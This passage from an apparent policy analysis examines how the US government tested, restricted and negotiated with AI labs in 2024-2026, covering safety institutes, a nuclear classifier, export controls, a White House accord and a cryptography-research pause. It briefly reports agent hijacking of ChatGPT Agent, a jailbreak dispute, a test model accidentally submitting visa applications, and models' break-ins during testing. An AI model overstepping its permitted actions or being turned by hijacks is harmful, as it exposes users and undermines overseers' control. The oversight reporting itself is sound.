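| Cryptography request, reported in December 2026 | A pause in code-breaking research | Apparently not | More secrecy, but no announced pause |

### Testing before release

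In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, access to major models before and after release so that it could assess their risks and capabilities, according to Decrypt's *OpenAI and Anthropic Open Up to US AI Safety Institute*. Britain's institute, founded in 2023, tests models on a similar voluntary basis. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes CAISI's mandate as reoriented around national security.

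Neither institute can block a release or make a lab fix what the testers find, but the tests have still been useful. In late 2024 the institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken control of a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

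The episode shows that government testers can find flaws a lab has missed. But any company would want to fix a flaw like this one, so the episode is little evidence of what a lab would do if a test result meant delaying a profitable release by three months.

### Questions about nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude's knowledge of them in 2024. It then helped Anthropic build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. A lab would struggle to build such a classifier alone, because much of the knowledge about which questions are dangerous is secret.

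Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier had been 96% accurate in preliminary tests and was already running on some of Claude's traffic. The tests used invented conversations, and real traffic is harder to classify because almost all of it is harmless. If 100 conversations in 10 million concerned building a weapon, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other labs, but no lab, including Anthropic, is obliged to use it.

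The NNSA's own laboratories use AI for nuclear work. CSIS reports that researchers at one of them, Sandia, are developing AI tools for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control. CSIS also expects AI simulations to reveal weaknesses in the stockpile before they become serious. The agency therefore wants AI to help its own staff with nuclear weapons and to refuse everyone else. These aims are consistent and fit the hypothesis closely.

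CSIS adds that these partnerships can themselves increase the risk of theft. A hacker trying to steal a lab's model might find an easier way in through a shared research network, and might come across information about nuclear weapons there.

### Early access and the export directive

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets AI labs give the government early access to some models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking and electronic-spying agency, decides how capable of hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the test is classified. A lab can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to any other "trusted partners",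 and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The procedure is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls the order a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, complained that the signed order still lets companies release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

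Officials then negotiated the details with the companies and finished in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that a month later, officials had still not published the result. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it.

The process may be less voluntary than it looks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't check whether officials forbade a release or a lab took their advice.

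The order also leaves the government's other legal powers intact. Ten days later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used one of them to send Anthropic an export-control directive. RUSI reports that the directive required the company to suspend all access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid compliance problems.

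The directive's immediate cause was a disagreement over a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which officials feared adversaries might exploit. The directive was therefore a safety measure, and it took effect at once. It was also very crude, because it treated a Canadian hospital's security team the same as a Chinese spy, and Americans lost access too. Some of the people it cut off were probably using the models to find and repair security flaws, which the executive order was meant to encourage.

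### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

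A model that Anthropic was testing accidentally submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In its first action, the task force that came with the accord responded by telling the labs to report such incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

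The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the task force and the companies agreed in early December:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

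A company could meet the December deadlines without making any model safer. It could hire an auditor on the 31st and publish a timetable, and the auditor would have no deadline for finishing. Large labs already have people who monitor safety, so forming a team may require little more than designating those people as one.

The auditors could still become important. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but someone else writes the accounting rules and the law punishes false accounts. Under the accord, each lab will write its own minimum standards and choose its own auditors. These auditors can check whether a lab keeps its promises, which would be new and useful, but not whether it has promised enough. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

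### The request to pause cryptography research

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic was still publishing this kind of research freely. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, neither of which threatened any system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

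Later findings were more serious. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials asked them to pause the research, partly for fear that China might steal it. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinates with it.

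In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two labs confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and begun strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

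On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency may have informally suggested something that the labs' staff understood as a request to stop. VandeHei did not know whether every lab had paused. The labs' statement shows that they accepted a good deal of secrecy, and it reads like an argument against stopping.

The NSA both protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes, so its request that the labs stop and say nothing could have been meant to keep a new method of attack for itself. Its public advice suggests that defence was its main concern. On 2 December it urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers and which the labs say does not share these weaknesses. If people follow that advice, the NSA will also lose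 the use of the weaknesses.

### Testing the hypothesis

None of these six measures restricts what the US government may do with a model. This is only moderate evidence for the hypothesis, because officials who want to limit their own agencies would normally give them orders rather than ask a lab for help.

In NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, the White House denies companies any power to block the military's systems but offers "willing" companies help against theft, including threat intelligence, staff vetting, joint security exercises and better protection for data centres. The memorandum specifically mentions "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers.

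The best counterexample is President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* notes that it applied mainly to the government rather than to companies. The framework that accompanied it banned some uses of AI, such as removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. So a president can limit how his own agencies use AI, but these limits lasted less than 20 months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) dismissed the old memorandum as a source of "ideological mandates".

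NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, requires systems that people can monitor and correct, and orders standard methods for testing national-security AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to rights. That criticism is fair about surveillance but less fair about testing, which the government has its own reason to take seriously because unreliable systems endanger its troops. The administration seems much more willing to regulate how well its AI works than to restrict what it is used for.

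The hypothesis is about the executive branch, and it fits Congress badly. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill would ban some uses of AI for surveillance, nuclear launch and killing. Legislators lose less from these bans because they don't run the agencies the bans would restrain.

There are also exceptions where officials have accepted less protection against accidents. Hegseth put speed ahead of alignment in his January memo, and Google must reportedly adjust its safety filters when the Pentagon asks. Trump's rejection of the May draft also suggests he will give up some security to avoid slowing the industry.

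Who controls a precaution explains several of these cases better than the kind of risk it addresses. Officials like precautions that they direct themselves, such as a secret NSA threshold or an export order, and dislike those a vendor can use against them. The October guidance on "ideological neutrality" fits this pattern, since it lets the Pentagon shape a model's answers. The accord is an exception because it lets the companies choose their own standards and auditors, and the administration seems to have cared more about speed than control in that case.

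### Influence and self-assessment

The cryptography episode is good evidence that labs can influence policy by working closely with officials. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies when it called for faster upgrades. VandeHei adds that the warning came sooner than the companies had expected, and that all three were pleased. If a lab had kept its findings to itself, banks and hospitals would have been exposed for longer.

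But this influence did not depend on a military contract. Anthropic was still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, but officials listened because it had information they needed. It had also helped shape policy in June, days after the export directive, when the White House began working with it on a way to assess how serious a model's flaws are. A lab can apparently refuse the Pentagon's terms and still advise the government on security.

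The influence was also limited to areas where the labs and the government wanted much the same thing. Anthropic signed the accord, but none of its published deadlines concerns surveillance or autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, who led the effort to remove Anthropic's two limits, is a vice-chair of the task force that oversees the accord.

Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that the models' break-ins during testing made her doubt that the labs were fit to help build guardrails at all. She also objected that their "risk forecasting" for the Pentagon is a conflict of interest. That objection applies more strongly to the accord, because it lets each lab set the standard it must meet, while forecasting is only advice.

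It applies differently to the cryptography findings. Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption on 30 November, and independent cryptographers studied it and concluded that it wasn't practical. The weaknesses behind the NSA's warning, however, are secret. Only the labs that found them and the officials who work with those labs have told the public that they pose no immediate threat. Both had good reason to reassure people, since the price of Bitcoin had plunged that week. They may well be right, and publishing the methods for others to check might do real harm. An outside panel with security clearances could check the claim without publishing anything.

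RUSI worries more about governments capturing labs than about labs capturing governments. Early access for officials is voluntary, but being a trusted partner can help a lab win contracts, and a company already designated a supply-chain risk would find it hard to refuse. Each lab negotiates alone, on terms its competitors can't see. RUSI thinks shared standards would help labs resist pressure.

The European Union does this more openly. Under published rules, its AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand information from developers, evaluate their general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help with evaluations. But RUSI also reports that labs are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The American and British institutes may have gained access more easily because they can't punish a lab for what they find.
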